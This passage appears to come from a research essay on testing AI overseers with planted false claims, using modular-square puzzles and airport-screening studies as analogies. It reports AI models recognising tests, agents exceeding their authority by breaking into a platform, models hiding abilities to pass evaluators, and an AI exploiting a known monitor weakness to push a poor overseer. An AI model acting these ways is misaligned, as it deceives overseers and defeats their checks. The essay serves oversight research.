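Errors planted in papers therefore test something that puzzles leave out. But they can't replace puzzles, because a better overseer could find the errors, as it could find the altered sentences in *DeepFact*.

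### Lies that touch other facts

A real lie usually leaves evidence elsewhere. An AI that falsely claims to have run an experiment has to explain why there is no data, log entry or computing bill. A false claim about whether a number is a square modulo N leaves no such evidence, so a puzzle may understate what an overseer can do on real work.

Mahran proves a result about how much cross-checking can help. It treats each source of information about what an AI did, such as its answer, its written reasoning or a system log, as a separate channel. When the AI controls one channel and the overseer rejects any set of inconsistent readings, the AI can pass off one situation as another only if every other channel gives the same reading in both. A log that the AI cannot alter may therefore expose a lie, but asking the AI for a longer explanation adds nothing, because the AI writes that too.

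A designer can build such connections into a puzzle. If x and y both have Jacobi symbol +1, their product is a square modulo N when both are squares or neither is, and otherwise it isn't. Modulo 77, for example, 6 is not a square, 4 is, and their product, 24, is not. An AI that calls 6 a square has to tell a second lie to stay consistent:

- If the overseer knows from another source that 4 is a square, the AI can say that 24 is one too.
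- If the overseer knows only that 24 is not a square, the AI can say that 4 isn't one either.
- If the overseer knows both facts, no consistent lie about 6 is left.

The designer can measure how well the overseer uses these outside facts by varying how many it receives. This is worth measuring because inspectors often don't make comparisons they could make. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a paper's results did not support its conclusions, although they had both. Real lies may give an overseer more to cross-check, but this helps only if the overseer does the cross-checking.

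### When the participants recognise the test

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with mock weapons and bombs. Some testers come from headquarters and others work at the airport they are testing. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), compared the two groups' results from about 15,600 tests. In each of three six-month periods, screeners caught local testers more often than those from headquarters, and the difference exceeded the limit the TSA had set for reliable results. The detection rates are classified.

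GAO found a likely explanation when its staff watched the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The local teams also assembled their own test bags, which may have made some of them easier to catch.

An AI overseer would recognise a bare question about squares modulo N as a test even more easily, since hardly anyone asks one in ordinary work, and it might then be more careful than usual. The designer can reduce this problem by placing the claim inside a larger job where it belongs, such as a review of encryption software, and by mixing test jobs with real ones.

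The AI being overseen may also recognise the test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. The problem remains. OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when facing a difficult or impossible task, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

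But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure does not measure how often the model recognised OpenAI's own test.

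A rate like that would noticeably weaken a planted test. Suppose an overseer catches 300 lies out of 300, but the AI recognised the test in 41.1% of the rounds and lied clumsily in those. Only about 177 rounds properly tested the overseer, so the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 1% to 1.7%.

A good reply to this objection is that, unlike a test of whether an AI misbehaves by its own choice, a planted test of an overseer doesn't depend on the AI believing that the situation is real. The designer openly tells the AI to lie or rewards it for lying, so the AI only has to lie as well as it can. To check its effort, the designer can set it against an overseer with a known weakness. If the AI fails to exploit even that, its failures to fool other overseers are little evidence that those overseers work. But an AI that wanted developers to adopt a poor overseer could pass this check by exploiting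 the known weakness without revealing the others.

### Learning the designer's habits

Many airports use software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that about a third looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. When the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag.

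A screener could therefore score well by looking for badly placed pictures instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that the images may contain other traces that screeners respond to unknowingly.

With squares modulo N, careful planting leaves no known trace, so the overseer can't learn to spot false claims from the numbers. But if one model writes all the false claims, the overseer may learn to recognise that model's usual phrasing. The designer should therefore include false claims written by models from other developers and other training runs that the overseer has not encountered. If an overseer catches 90% of lies from a familiar model but only 55% from an unfamiliar one, it has mostly learned about the familiar model.

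The test material also needs regular replacement. The TSA's page *Covert Testing* says that when officers begin to discover the testers' methods consistently, the testers start again with harder ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where at least 10% of the images changed every year. Screeners' scores still rose over four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the pictures.

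### How well planted scores predict real ones

The most direct evidence on whether results on planted tests carry over comes from the same airport. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' results on 1.2 million projected images with their results on 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items. A screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation above average had about 46% better odds of catching one, which would raise the catch rate from 79% to roughly 85%.

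So scores on the planted images helped to identify the better screeners but overstated everyone's ability, because screeners found more of the planted items than of the smuggled ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite was less encouraging, with a modest correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of score in one dataset and none in another.

In the United States, undercover officers got mock weapons and explosives past screeners more than 70% of the time, according to IFSEC Global. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of projected items. The tests also differed in country and difficulty, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to planting, but a score on planted items can't be taken as a detection rate for real ones.

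Easy tests are also worse at distinguishing between screeners. At first, 93 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. Four years later, when average scores were higher, reaching 70% took 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A planted test likewise needs lies that a sizable share of overseers miss.

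Planted tests can also differ from real work in how often problems appear, and people are more likely to miss rare ones. The software at this airport added a prohibited item to 2.9% of images, partly to keep screeners alert, since real bombs and guns are much rarer. If half the claims in a planted test are false, an overseer that knows this may be far more suspicious than it would be at work, where it might meet one lie in a thousand claims.

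Alarms are also less reliable when lies are rare. If an overseer flags 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones, 19 of every 20 alarms are correct when half the claims are false. When one claim per thousand is false, only about one alarm in 54 is correct, and the people who follow up the alarms may stop taking them seriously. The designer should run some rounds in which lies are rare, although collecting 300 false claims at a rate of one per thousand takes about 300,000 rounds.

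### Differences the measurements cannot register

Two overseers can get identical scores on a planted test but behave quite differently on real work. Mahran offers a theory of when this can happen. The theory describes an agent by its partition, which sorts everything the agent might encounter into groups. The agent can't tell the members of a group apart, so it responds to all of them in the same way.

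One example uses 20 worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. Two solutions share each answer, and an evaluator that reads only the final answer can't tell them apart. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends each solution to another agent and accepts any reply that looks to it like the solution it sent.

An agent that reads only the final answer can pass every time by sending back any solution with the same answer. An agent that also reads the reasoning can do this too, so the evaluator cannot tell the two agents apart. But an agent that misreads every 8 as a 3 gives the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether they have an 8 or a 3, so it must fail on at least one of them.

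Passing every case shows that an agent makes all the distinctions the evaluator makes, but the agent may also make distinctions the evaluator doesn't. An agent hiding an ability can therefore pass while an honest but weaker agent fails. A detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment would then accuse the honest agent and clear the one hiding an ability. If an agent copies a weaker one exactly, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell them apart.

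In a planted test, the designer evaluates the overseer. Suppose one overseer rejects false claims because it checks the arguments, and another because it has noticed that this AI writes "clearly" when it lies. If their verdicts agree and the designer records nothing else, the results will not show this difference. The designer can detect it by also recording the overseers' questions and reasons, or by adding rounds in which true claims contain "clearly" too.

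This follows Mahran's main recommendation to improve the evaluator rather than put more pressure on the examinee. An extra monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing monitors cannot, so adding copies of the same judge doesn't help. Mahran also recommends using channels that the examinee cannot influence, and a control group of honest but weak examinees to measure how often a detector wrongly flags honest ones.

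Modifying a model can also reveal abilities that its behaviour doesn't show. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 model-benchmark pairs, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability to do the tasks.

The theorems show that a suitable imitation exists, not that an agent is likely to produce it. An agent might be unable to compute it or might misjudge what the evaluator can see. The theorems also assume that an agent can either always or never tell two things apart, but real agents often succeed only some of the time.

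### Does a failure show more than a success?

Defenders of planted tests can answer many of these objections by arguing that a failure shows a real weakness, while a success shows little unless the lies were varied and strong. This reasoning is sound for a general claim such as "this overseer catches lies", because one counterexample refutes it and no number of successes can prove it.

The argument that results on planted puzzles carry over to real work is strongest when the overseer had everything it needed to catch a false claim. An overseer that could have asked for a certificate, but accepted a false claim because the AI sounded confident, would not obviously do better on real work. The medical reviewers fit this pattern, since they missed most of the planted errors and most of the real deficiencies.

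A failure means less in some other cases. When the AI can give no evidence for any claim, the overseer cannot avoid wrong guesses, and only its confidence in them counts as a weakness. An overseer that relies on cross-checking may do badly on an isolated puzzle but well on a real project with logs and data. An overseer may also fail because it misunderstood an unfamiliar task. The designer can test for this with easy rounds in which the AI supplies the certificate. An overseer that fails those rounds needs clearer instructions before its other failures can be interpreted.

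Mahran sees the opposite asymmetry, in which success proves that an agent can draw a distinction but failure proves little unless the agent was trying. The two views are compatible because they concern different claims. An overseer that reliably separates 300 lies from 300 truths has shown that it can tell those apart, but it might still miss a different kind of lie.

Even without settling that, success can help a developer choose between two overseers. The developer needs to know only which is better, and the airport results suggest that planted tests can help rank them. Success also generalizes further when a theorem covers every lying strategy, as it does for the interactive proof about squares, but few claims in research or policy have such a proof.

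For everything else, the designer needs a way to judge whether the lies were varied and strong, and could adapt one from software testing. In mutation testing, engineers make small deliberate changes to a program, called mutants, and see whether their tests catch them. Mahran describes a rule from that field for discarding redundant mutants. If at least one test catches mutant A, and every test that catches A also catches mutant B, then B is redundant.

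A designer can apply the same rule to lies by trying them on a varied panel of overseers. If every overseer that catches a subtle lie also catches a clumsy one, the clumsy lie is redundant. If removing redundant lies reduces a set of 300 to four, an overseer that caught all 300 has passed a test of only four lies.
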